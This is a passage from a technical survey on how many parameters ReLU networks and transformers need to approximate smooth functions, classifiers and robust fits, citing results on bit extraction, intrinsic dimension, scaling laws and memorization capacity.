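At the fastest rate, the size grows as ε^(−d/(2β)). With ten inputs and β = 1, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters instead of 1,024. The same plain fully connected architecture, with width 2d + 10 (30 for ten inputs), comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate for every smoothness β if all additional parameters go into depth.

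The jumps are unavoidable. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that if the parameters of any approximation method depend continuously on the target, the error can't fall faster than P^(−β/d) over the whole class. To see why, we can divide the cube into n cells and consider targets that are sums of bumps, one per cell, with heights between −a and a and at least one bump of full height. These targets form what is topologically an (n − 1)-dimensional sphere. If P is smaller than n, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that a continuous choice of weights gives some target f and its mirror image −f the same weights. The network computes the same function for both, so its error on one of them is at least a. Cells with sides of length h leave room for bumps of height proportional to h^β, and there are h^(−d) cells, which gives the rate.

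### Bit extraction

The faster networks store many values in the digits of a single weight. Suppose f has one input and Lipschitz constant 1, and we round it down to a multiple of h at points spaced h apart. From one point to the next, the rounded value rises by h, stays the same or falls by h. One base-3 digit per step is therefore enough to record f to within 2h, and a single number between 0 and 1 can hold the digits for any number of steps.

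To use such a weight, the network has to extract its digits one at a time, a technique called bit extraction. In base 2, for example, the network doubles the weight. If the result is at least 1, the first digit is 1; otherwise, it is 0. The network then subtracts the digit and repeats. Starting from 0.6875, the doubled values are 1.375, 0.75, 1.5 and 1, so the digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The test for "at least 1" is a jump, which two ReLUs can replace with a steep ramp. The ramp has to fit between the values that can occur, so it must get steeper as the weight holds more digits. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers, and the network adds up the steps until it reaches the point it needs.

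The halved exponent comes from a trade-off between storage and decoding. The cube has about n = ε^(−d/β) small cells, each with its own value. If q weights store n/q values each, the network needs q parameters for storage and a decoder whose depth is proportional to n/q. One decoder is enough for all q weights, because the network decodes only one of them for each input. The total, q + n/q, is smallest when q = √n = ε^(−d/(2β)). In the example with ten inputs, 100,000 weights each store 100,000 values. For β above 1, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk store Taylor coefficients the same way, since the coefficients in one cell nearly determine those in the next.

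The weights jump because a tiny change in f can push a rounded value past a multiple of h. If this happens to the first value recorded after the starting point, the step before that value increases by one and the step after it decreases by one, so the weight jumps by 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Training, by contrast, changes weights in small steps, and a later section discusses its results.

### Lower bounds from the VC dimension

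A network architecture that can approximate every function in a smoothness class must be able to produce a huge number of sign patterns. For example, with ten inputs, smoothness β = 1 and error ε = 0.1, a grid with five points along each axis, slightly more than 0.2 apart, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 points. Each point is the center of a cone with slope 1 and height slightly above 0.1. Each cone can point up or down, and every choice of directions gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1. A network within 0.1 of such a function has the same sign as the function at every grid point, so the architecture can label the points with plus and minus in every possible way.

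An architecture's VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points for which it can do this. In this example, the VC dimension must be at least 9,765,625. For general β, bumps of height proportional to h^β replace the cones, and the VC dimension must be at least a constant times ε^(−d/β).

Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that a ReLU network with P parameters and depth L has a VC dimension of at most C · P · L · ln P, where C is a fixed number. Yarotsky combines the two bounds:

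c · ε^(−d/β) ≤ C · P · L · ln P.

If L grows only as log P, then P must be at least about ε^(−d/β), up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the weights vary discontinuously with the target function, so the construction with Taylor polynomials is nearly optimal for networks of that depth. Since L can't exceed P, more depth can at most replace P by roughly P² in the bound, which gives P ≥ c · ε^(−d/(2β)). (An older bound by Goldberg and Jerrum removes the logarithm here.) Bit extraction reaches this limit, so no other ReLU construction can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For inputs with 4,096 coordinates, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is still about 10²⁰⁴⁸ parameters, ignoring constants.

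Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, gives the exact rate in terms of width and depth for fully connected networks with weights of bounded size. For every β > 0, the smallest error that such networks can guarantee is of the order of

(W² L² log W)^(−β/d).

At a fixed depth, W² is proportional to P, and the error falls as P^(−β/d) apart from the logarithm. At a fixed width, L² is proportional to P², and the error falls as P^(−2β/d). The constants in Nagler's theorem are at most powers of d, which improves on constructions that need 3^d copies of a network. But these constants multiply the error, the width and the depth. To reach a given ε, the constant in front of the error has to be raised to the power d/β, so the parameter count can still contain a factor exponential in d.

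Weights of bounded size may still need many digits. Nagler's lower bound comes from comparing the information in the target with the information the network can hold, which is on the order of W²L² log W. With about W²L parameters, that is about L log W per parameter, so the precision has to grow with depth.

### How much one parameter can hold

Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, completed the picture for targets that are smooth only on average. Sobolev and Besov classes limit the derivatives on average instead of at every point, so a function may be steep or rough in a few small places. If the derivatives are bounded in the average with exponent q (q = 2 is the root mean square and q = ∞ the worst case) and the error is an average with exponent p, the condition is

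1/q − 1/p < β/d.

Whenever it holds, networks of width 25d + 31 reach an error proportional to L^(−2β/d). Since the width is fixed, the error is again proportional to P^(−2β/d), and Siegel proves that no ReLU network can do better in terms of P. Previously, mathematicians had proved this only when both measures are worst-case. The new case was harder because such targets can require an adaptive grid. Most entries in the list of stored values are then zero, and Siegel found an optimal way to pack such lists into weights.

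Siegel adds that the parameters in these networks are not encodable, meaning that the number of bits needed per parameter grows without bound as the network grows. This makes the fast rate inherently unstable in practice. Any method that runs on a computer stores its parameters in some total number of bits N, and the best possible error over the class is then proportional to N^(−β/d), without the factor of two in the fast rate's exponent.

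The cones show why. Any two of the 2^9,765,625 functions differ by more than 0.2 at some grid point, so no network is within 0.1 of both. Each function needs its own setting of the weights, and the weights together must hold at least 9,765,625 bits. With 16 bits per weight, that means at least 610,352 parameters, whatever the depth. In general, with b bits per weight,

P · b ≥ c · ε^(−d/β).

So a parameter count means little without the number of bits per parameter. In the example with 100,000 weights, each weight has to hold 100,000 base-3 digits, or about 158,000 bits. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the digits from all the weights would fill about a billion parameters. The slower networks don't have this problem, because their weights need only about log(1/ε) bits each. For the same reason, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) measures a model's size as the number of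 parameters multiplied by the bits each one needs.

Other activations make it possible to pack even more information into each weight. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk show that with a periodic activation such as the sine, the error falls almost exponentially in the number of parameters. A ReLU network must read the digits of a weight in order, whereas a network with periodic units can find the digit it needs by repeatedly halving the search range. All the information about the target is then stored in one weight. With activations made of infinitely many pieces, a fixed number of units is enough for any accuracy. For instance, one could build an activation by joining together a list of polynomials that contains a close match for every continuous function of one variable. A single unit can then approximate any such function if its bias shifts the input to the right place in the list. The activation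 with 3d + 2 units from the first section works on a similar principle. In all these cases, the number of parameters stays small only because each weight can have unlimited digits.

Trained language models store far less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together amount to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Because the facts were random, the models could only memorize them, and the researchers could calculate from a model's recall accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged,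 but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits that no model could predict. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorized rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision during training from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no additional information about the strings. The true capacity may be higher, since training may not find the best weights.

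*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The estimates may differ because one is based on facts that a model learned from varied sentences and the other on random tokens in fixed strings. Junk in the training data can also greatly reduce the capacity available for useful content. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures, and a third as much at 300.

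*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measured the smallest dimension at which a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) memorizes N items perfectly. This dimension grew only logarithmically with N over the range tested. The growth can't stay logarithmic indefinitely if the items are random, because their information grows in proportion to N, and a model of that dimension with fixed depth and precision could store only about (log N)² bits.

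In the example with ten inputs, a network that used all 16 bits of every weight would need at least 610,352 parameters. If a network that approximates a smooth function stored only 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, that minimum would rise to between 2.7 and 4.9 million.

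## Structure that lowers the count

The bounds so far cover inputs from anywhere in the cube and the hardest function with a given smoothness. For 4,096 inputs, even the best of these bounds gives an impractically large number of parameters. The count can be far lower if the inputs occupy only a small part of the cube, or if the target is a combination of simpler functions. In this section, D is the number of input coordinates, and d is the smaller number that replaces it in the exponent.

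### Inputs of low intrinsic dimension

A curve that winds through a space with 4,096 coordinates is still one-dimensional, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate a point on it. The Minkowski dimension extends this idea to irregular sets. The covering number N(h) of a set is the smallest number of cubes with sides of length h that cover it. Halving h roughly doubles the covering number of a curve and quadruples that of a surface. In general, the Minkowski dimension is the limit of

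log N(h) / log(1/h)

as h tends to zero (strictly, the upper limit). It need not be a whole number. The Cantor set, which remains after repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, needs 2^k intervals of length 3^(−k), so its dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, proved that fully connected ReLU networks can approximate any function with smoothness β on a set of Minkowski dimension d with a worst-case error of order

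(WL)^(−2β/d),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the depth. This is the known rate for the full cube, with d in place of D. For networks of moderate depth, the number of parameters is then about ε^(−d/β). With 4,096 coordinates, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁰ if the inputs have intrinsic dimension 10, compared with 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ if they fill the cube.

The theorem can still be useful for real data with a little noise in every coordinate, even though such noise raises the Minkowski dimension to D. The proof only needs a bound on the covering number at one scale, h = ε^(1/β), and noise smaller than about a third of h hardly changes that number.

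The difficult part of the proof is storing the Taylor coefficients. As in the earlier constructions, the network divides the cube into cells and stores coefficients for each. When the inputs fill the cube, the network can number the cells row by row, compute the number of an input's cell and look up the coefficients. But when the inputs fall in only about h^(−d) of the h^(−D) cells, almost all the numbers go to empty cells, and no simple formula numbers the occupied cells consecutively. Nakada and Imaizumi had avoided this problem in 2020 by using extremely wide networks in which most weights are zero.

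Nagler and Langer instead prove a new memorization result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width W and depth L can reproduce arbitrary labels for W²L² points, as long as the points are not too close together. The network first maps each point to a position on a line, keeping different points apart. A piecewise linear function then assigns two numbers to each stretch of the line, and their digits encode the positions and labels of the points there. Finally, the network extracts the digits, compares the stored positions with the input's position, and outputs the matching label. A network of width 100 and depth 100 has about a million parameters and can memorize 100 million points, but its weights again need many digits.

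Among networks with similarly bounded weights, these are as small as possible, up to constants, if one architecture has to work for every set of dimension d. Such an architecture needs about ε^(−d/β) · log(1/ε) bits of information, while ε^(−d/β) bits are enough for a single set known in advance. The extra factor of log(1/ε) comes from having to record where the set lies.

### Combinations of functions of few variables

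The count can be low even for high-dimensional inputs if the target has a suitable structure. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) studied targets computed in stages, each applying functions to the previous stage's results. If each function has at most t variables and smoothness β, about ε^(−t/β) nonzero parameters are enough for error ε, up to logarithmic factors. When t and β differ between stages, the largest ratio t/β sets the exponent. The number of inputs affects only the constant.

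For example, suppose a score depends on ten features of a response, such as its accuracy, length and politeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a sum of functions of two features, one for each of the 45 pairs. Politeness may then matter more in long responses, but no effect involves three features at once. Suppose each function has Lipschitz constant 1/45, so the score has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Approximating each function to within 0.1/45 is then enough to approximate the score to within 0.1. By the formula with all constants set to 1, this takes a grid of 10 by 10 cells per pair, or 4,500 cells in total. A score with the same Lipschitz constant but no such structure takes 10¹⁰ cells.

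| Features | Pairs | Cells for a sum over pairs | Cells without structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4,500 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 190 | 19,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The saving disappears quickly if the structure is only approximately right. One function of six features adds a million cells, over 200 times as many as all 45 pairs combined.

Later stages also matter if they are steep. Suppose the score is the square root of the sum over pairs. Because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, an error of 0.01 in the sum can become an error of 0.1 in the score. Keeping the score's error to 0.1 therefore takes 100 parts along each axis for each pair, or 10,000 cells instead of 100. Schmidt-Hieber's formula accounts for this by multiplying β by the smoothness of every later function whose smoothness is below 1. The square root has smoothness 1/2, so β is halved here.

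The same structure reduces the data needed. With n noisy examples and β = 1, the mean squared error falls roughly as n^(−1/2) for functions of two variables and as n^(−1/6) for functions of ten. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples with two variables and 64 times as many with ten. Schmidt-Hieber proves that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

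Such structure also gives networks an advantage over wavelets, which do equally well on the plain smoothness classes. If the target is a Lipschitz function of the sum of ten inputs, the squared error of a well-fitted network falls with the sample size n as n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, because the first layer can compute the sum and the remaining layers only have to fit a function of one variable. Wavelet estimators can't do better than n^(−1/6), the rate for a general Lipschitz function of ten inputs.

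Nagler and Langer combine the two kinds of structure. In their theorem, each function in the composition may depend on few variables or receive inputs from a low-dimensional set, and the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness again determines the rate. Errors grow from stage to stage, so their proof divides the tolerance by ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ for ℓ stages with Lipschitz constants at most C. For three stages and C = 1, the divisor is 24, so functions of two variables with β = 1 need 24² = 576 times as many cells.

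These theorems don't explain how training would find the right decomposition, but in small experiments it does. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) trained networks of many sizes to imitate the sum of three fixed networks, each with three inputs of its own. The loss fell with size about as fast as it did when the target was a single three-input network, even though the sum had nine inputs. When the target was the sum of a three-input network and a six-input network, the six-input network determined the rate, as the theory predicts.

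### Barron's class

In 1993, Andrew Barron found a class of functions for which the rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs at all. The class consists of functions that are sums of waves with different directions and frequencies. Barron's constant C is the total amplitude of the waves, each weighted by its frequency. If C is finite, a network with one hidden layer of m units can reach a root-mean-square error of about C/√m for any distribution of inputs. (Barron's units were S-shaped, but two ReLUs can replace each of them.)

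The proof works by sampling. A function in the class is C times the average of infinitely many simple units, weighted by some probability distribution. If we draw m units at random from that distribution and average them, the average error shrinks as 1/√m. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. At least one sample of m units must have an error no larger than the average, so a network with that error exists.

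With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 100 units, or 1,201 parameters for ten inputs and 409,801 for 4,096 inputs.

The exponent in Barron's bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs D, but C can grow exponentially with D. In the previous section, cones at 5^D grid points could each point up or down. Suppose the error is measured only at those points, and the cones are smoothed slightly so that C is finite. Since the directions are independent, the number of units needed to match an arbitrary pattern, even on average, grows nearly as fast as 5^D. By Barron's theorem, about (C/ε)² units are enough, so C must grow nearly as fast as 5^(D/2) for some patterns. At that rate, adding ten inputs multiplies C by about 3,000.

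Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu later proved a converse for a version of the class suited to ReLU. A function belongs to the class if it is the limit of networks with one hidden layer and a certain measure of the size of their weights stays bounded. So Barron's class describes quite precisely what one hidden layer can do without large weights. We would still need a separate argument to establish whether a given target, such as human approval of a text, belongs to it.

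### Measured dimensions of text

Researchers can't measure the intrinsic dimension of text directly, so they measure the intrinsic dimension of the vectors inside language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated it layer by layer in six models whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates, and found that it peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six. Estimates in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) ranged from 5 to 38, for vectors with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. On Wikipedia text, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found dimensions orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which was always above 3,500.

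Even if the dimension is about 20, the count can still be large. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10²⁰ cells, and getting down to about a million requires a tolerance as loose as 0.5.

The estimates are also uncertain. They rely on distances between neighboring points, since in d dimensions the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d. A common method, TwoNN, divides the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbor by the distance to its nearest neighbor. The median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.008 in 90, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart. Sharma and Kaplan found that such methods are fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimate higher dimensions.

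Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. The layers of most networks are Lipschitz functions, which cannot raise the dimension of a set, yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers, including in the three language models they tested. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

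Their argument is right about the dimension in the strict sense, which concerns arbitrarily small distances. But text has dimension zero in that sense, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length. The theorem by Nagler and Langer depends instead on the covering number at the scale ε^(1/β), which a layer can raise by stretching small differences. The estimates don't measure this covering number either. If 10,000 points spread over a 20-dimensional set, neighbors are typically about 0.6 of the set's width apart, so the estimate describes the set at that coarse scale and not at a scale of 0.1.

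The scale can change the estimated dimension a great deal. In a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 across different texts, but only about 7 within a single passage. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) explains how such differences can arise. The researchers took 10,000 vectors for nouns in context and varied the number of distinct nouns. When the estimate uses fewer neighbors than there are examples of each noun, the neighbors are mostly the same noun, so the estimate reflects how one word varies with its context. With more neighbors, it reflects the variety of the vocabulary. For 128 neighbors, the switch comes at about 78 distinct nouns.

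The choice of sample can reverse a comparison between word classes. Nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions when the sample contained 43 prepositions and more than 2,600 nouns. With 25 of each and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

### Transformers and scaling laws

Researchers can also look for low-dimensional structure by measuring how quickly real models improve as they get larger. In a pattern known as a scaling law, a language model's loss falls roughly as P^(−α), where P is the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan proposed that α reflects the intrinsic dimension of the data. If a network divides a d-dimensional set into P pieces and fits a linear function on each, the squared error falls as P^(−4/d), the usual rate for β = 2. They argue that a language model's loss behaves like a squared error after subtracting the part that no model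 can remove.

The prediction worked well when they controlled the target. They trained networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 relevant inputs, and 4/α closely matched the measured dimension. For GPT-2, however, α was 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but they measured 90 or more. Their theory allows this because a target with additional structure can be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests. In that case, the dimension no longer predicts the exponent.

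*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to the dimension of the data. In its experiments, merging the categories of an image classifier into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, which suggests it depends mostly on the inputs, not the labels.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a theorem for transformers that approximate targets with β at most 1 on a smooth d-dimensional surface. Their construction stores intermediate results in roughly one token per grid cell. Attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, can multiply two numbers stored in different tokens, so the network doesn't need Yarotsky's sawteeth for its products. Multiplying d factors in pairs takes about log₂ d rounds, so the number of transformer blocks depends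 on d but not on ε. The depth of the feed-forward layers inside the blocks still grows as log(1/ε) when the surface is curved.

The parameter count is about ε^(−d/β), the same as for ordinary ReLU networks, so the squared error falls as P^(−2β/d). These transformers differ from real ones in two important ways: their attention uses ReLU instead of softmax, and the number of tokens has to grow with the required accuracy.

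To predict how the error falls with data, Havrilla and Liao added an estimation error of about P/n, for n examples, to the approximation error. Choosing P to make the two errors equal gives a squared error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)). They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple children's stories, estimated d from the final layer and assumed β = 1. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. Predictions for model size were less accurate.

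The two formulas can also predict one exponent from the other without measuring d. The table includes two such predictions, for GPT-2 and for Chinchilla (a 2022 study of how to balance model size and data), along with a rival theory's predictions.

| Theory | Exponent | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | GPT-2, model size, from d ≥ 90 | 0.044 or less | 0.076 |
| Havrilla and Liao | Three datasets, data, from d | within 0.02 of measured | 0.10 to 0.15 |
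| Havrilla and Liao | GPT-2, data, from model size | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Havrilla and Liao | Chinchilla, data, from model size | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Rival theory | Children's stories, data | 0.185 | consistent |
| Rival theory | Wikipedia, data | 0.141 | consistent |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With β = 1, the model-size exponent for GPT-2 implies that d is about 26, while the one for Chinchilla implies about 6, although both studies used general text. A likely reason is that the Chinchilla study subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and the GPT-2 fit did not. The theory concerns only the removable part, but Havrilla and Liao fitted their own exponents to the whole loss. A margin of 0.02 is also wide, since around an exponent of 0.12 it covers every dimension from 12 to 18. And because the exponents depend only on the ratio d/β, a low dimension and a smooth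 target can produce the same exponents.

The rival theory, from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), relies on the weak correlation between distant words in a text rather than on intrinsic dimension. Suppose the correlation at distance t falls as t^(−b). With n words of training data, the sampling noise is about n^(−1/2), so a model can only detect correlations up to a distance of about n^(1/(2b)). If the uncertainty about the next word, given the previous t words, approaches its limit as t^(−a), the removable loss falls as n^(−a/(2b)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured a = 0.325 and b = 0.88 for the children's stories, so a/(2b) is 0.185, and the losses of trained models agreed with this. The tests only covered dependencies across a few tens of words, and the theory predicts the effect of more data, not of more parameters.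 Still, it means that a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence that text is low-dimensional.

### Constants that still depend on D

A small exponent doesn't help if the constant in front grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, D. Nagler and Langer don't track their constants, which depend on D and β, but they note that such constants typically do grow this way. For 4,096 coordinates, a factor of just 2^D would be about 10¹²³³, which would cancel any realistic saving from a lower exponent.

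Havrilla and Liao partly answer this objection with a bound on squared error after training that grows only linearly with D. However, the bound also grows with the number of nearly flat patches needed to cover the surface, and a tightly curled surface needs many. The constants that depend on d are also large. For a full 20-dimensional cube with β = 1, Lipschitz constant 1 and ε = 0.1, the grid in their proof has about 10¹⁶⁶ points. Most of these points have the same avoidable source as in Yarotsky's proof, but removing it still leaves about 10³³.

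Another approach is to reduce the number of coordinates first. If a linear map to k coordinates roughly preserves the distances between points of the set, the network can apply it in its first layer with kD weights, and the rest of the network depends on k instead of D. When β = 1, the only other drawback is a slightly larger Lipschitz constant. For smooth surfaces, a random map usually works if k is larger than d by a factor that grows with log D. Jiao, Shen, Lin and Huang used this idea in 2023 to prove error bounds whose constants are only polynomial in D. But k replaces d in the exponent, so the rate is worse than the one Nagler and Langer prove.

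## Classifiers, decision boundaries and robustness

Most of the targets so far have been continuous, while a classifier's target jumps at the boundary between classes. But a classifier only has to put each input on the right side of that boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space.

### Jumps and smooth boundaries

A ReLU network is continuous, so it must be off by about one half somewhere near the jump. Suppose a continuous function g is within e of the target everywhere, and let x be a point on the boundary. There are inputs with label 0 arbitrarily close to x, so g(x) ≤ e. There are also inputs with label 1 arbitrarily close to x, so g(x) ≥ 1 − e. Therefore e is at least ½. The same argument shows that for a jump of any height, the error is at least half the jump.

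Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, determined how the average error depends on network size when the decision boundary is smooth. Here, smooth means that near each of its points the boundary is the graph of a function u with smoothness β that gives one coordinate in terms of the others, such as x₁ = u(x₂, …, x_d).

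A network can approximate u, subtract the result from x₁ and turn the difference into a label with a steep ramp made of two ReLUs. If the approximation is off by at most δ and the ramp is equally narrow, the labels are wrong only in a strip of thickness about δ. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, that strip contains a share of about δ of them. Since u has d − 1 variables, this takes about δ^(−(d−1)/β) parameters. The root-mean-square error is about √δ, so reducing it to ε takes

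P ≈ c · ε^(−2(d−1)/β).

The table sets c = 1 and uses ten inputs.

| Smoothness β of the boundary | P for 10% wrong labels | P for 1% wrong labels (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 32,000 | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁶ |

These networks don't get deeper as the tolerance shrinks. With ten inputs and β = 2, 44 hidden layers are always enough.

The rate is also nearly the best possible. If we divide the boundary into small patches, each patch can bulge outward or inward independently, and the weights must encode each patch's direction. Petersen and Voigtlaender prove that if each weight holds a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), the number of weights can fall below this rate by at most a logarithmic factor. Their proof covers every activation function that equals zero at zero.

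The same parameter count applies when the target varies smoothly on each side of the boundary instead of being constant, which is a natural model for a reward with a sudden penalty. The target can even be less smooth on each side than the boundary is. With ten inputs and β = 2 for the boundary, a smoothness of 1.11 on each side is enough to keep the same rate for the root-mean-square error. If the label depends on the input only through k smooth features, k replaces d in the exponent.

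### The margin condition

Labels are often uncertain, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. If η(x) is the probability that the right label is 1, choosing the less likely label raises the probability of a mistake at x by |2η(x) − 1|. That is 2 percentage points when η(x) = 0.51 and 90 points when η(x) = 0.95. The excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one, is the average of this increase over all inputs, counted as zero where the classifier chooses the more likely label. The more likely label is hard to identify when η(x) is near 1/2, but choosing the other one there adds little to the excess error.

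Alexandre Tsybakov's margin condition, also known as the noise condition, makes close calls rare:

Pr( |2η(X) − 1| < t ) ≤ C · t^q for every t > 0.

With q = 0 this restricts nothing, and a larger q makes inputs with η near ½ rarer. Suppose a network approximates η to within ξ and chooses label 1 whenever its output exceeds ½. It can choose wrongly only where |2η − 1| is at most 2ξ, and each wrong choice raises the probability of error at that input by at most 2ξ. The excess error is therefore at most C · (2ξ)^(q+1). Kim, Ohn and Kim (2018), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, use an argument of this kind to reduce the parameter count for an excess error of e from about e^(−d/β) to about e^(−d/(β(q+1))).

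The table is for ten inputs, β = 1, C = 1 and an excess error of 0.01. Its last column comes from the convergence rate that Kim and colleagues prove for n examples, n^(−β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d)), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

| q | Required accuracy ξ | Cells by the formula, ξ^(−d/β) | Examples needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 10²³ | 4,096 times as many |
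| 1 | 0.05 | 10¹³ | 91 times as many |
| 3 | 0.16 | 10⁸ | 13 times as many |

The last row, with q = 3, requires a distribution with few inputs near the decision boundary as well as a clear-cut labeling rule. If η is Lipschitz, every input within a distance t of the boundary has |2η − 1| at most proportional to t. When inputs are spread evenly, the share of inputs within that distance is also proportional to t, so q can't exceed 1.

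Kim and colleagues also study that case, and use the name "margin condition" only for it. They assume that an input falls within a distance r of the boundary with probability at most proportional to r^m. For a boundary with smoothness β, the required size is then about e^(−(d−1)/(βm)). With ten inputs, β = 1 and e = 0.01, this is 10¹⁸ for m = 1 and 10⁶ for m = 3. As m grows, the learning rate approaches n^(−(q+1)/(q+2)), which doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

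They blended photographs of cats and dogs and found that the mixtures near the boundary looked unrealistic, which they took as evidence that images satisfy this condition with a large m. This evidence is weak because a blend of two photographs of the same cat can also look unrealistic. The experiment also doesn't measure how many real photographs lie close to the boundary.

Kim and colleagues' convergence rate is not optimal when the boundary is smooth but η need not be. With ten inputs, β = 1 and q = 1, halving the excess error takes 1,448 times as many examples by their bound and 64 times as many by the best possible rate. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting* (Meyer, 2022) closed this gap up to a logarithmic factor. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) also focuses on the boundary, on the grounds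 that estimating η first essentially reduces classification to regression.

The loss function affects what the network has to approximate. If the labels are −1 and 1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) is lowest on average when f(x) is the more likely label. The logistic loss, which reward models also use, is lowest when f(x) is the log-odds log(η/(1 − η)). The log-odds contain more information than the label and grow without bound as η approaches 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore expect the logistic loss to be worse in general, but they prove a fast rate for it when almost all labels are nearly certain and few inputs lie near the boundary. In their experiments on pairs of similar digits and on cats and dogs, the two losses never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points in accuracy.

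*Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) gives a more general bound on the logistic loss of a trained network on new data, and uses it to bound the misclassification error. In *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) assume the margin condition and that η has the kind of structure Schmidt-Hieber studied, but they also allow maxima among its component functions. Under these assumptions, networks trained with the hinge loss learn at the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The next section covers the margin condition's counterpart for preferences.

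### The law of robustness

A classifier can be right on almost every input and still change its answer when someone slightly alters an input to create an adversarial example. A small Lipschitz constant protects against this. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, and the classifier has Lipschitz constant Λ and outputs 1 at x. Then its output is positive at every point less than 1/Λ from x.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this protection can require many more parameters than fitting the data does. They consider n training points in d dimensions whose labels contain noise with average variance σ². A function that has learned the true pattern and ignores the noise has a mean squared error of about σ². A network whose training error is clearly lower must have memorized some of the noise, and with high probability every such network satisfies

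Λ ≥ c · √(nd/P),

where c depends on how far the error is below the noise level, and logarithmic factors are left out. A smooth fit, with Λ around 1, therefore needs about nd parameters.

The theorem has two main conditions. The weights may grow at most as a power of n and d, because networks with three layers and enormous weights can evade the law. (For networks of depth L, the general bound is also weaker by a factor of √L.) And the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is almost constant on them:

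Pr( |f(X) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt²/(2CΛ²)).

The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is an example. With d = 1,000, Λ = 1 and C = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.2 or more on at most four in a billion inputs.

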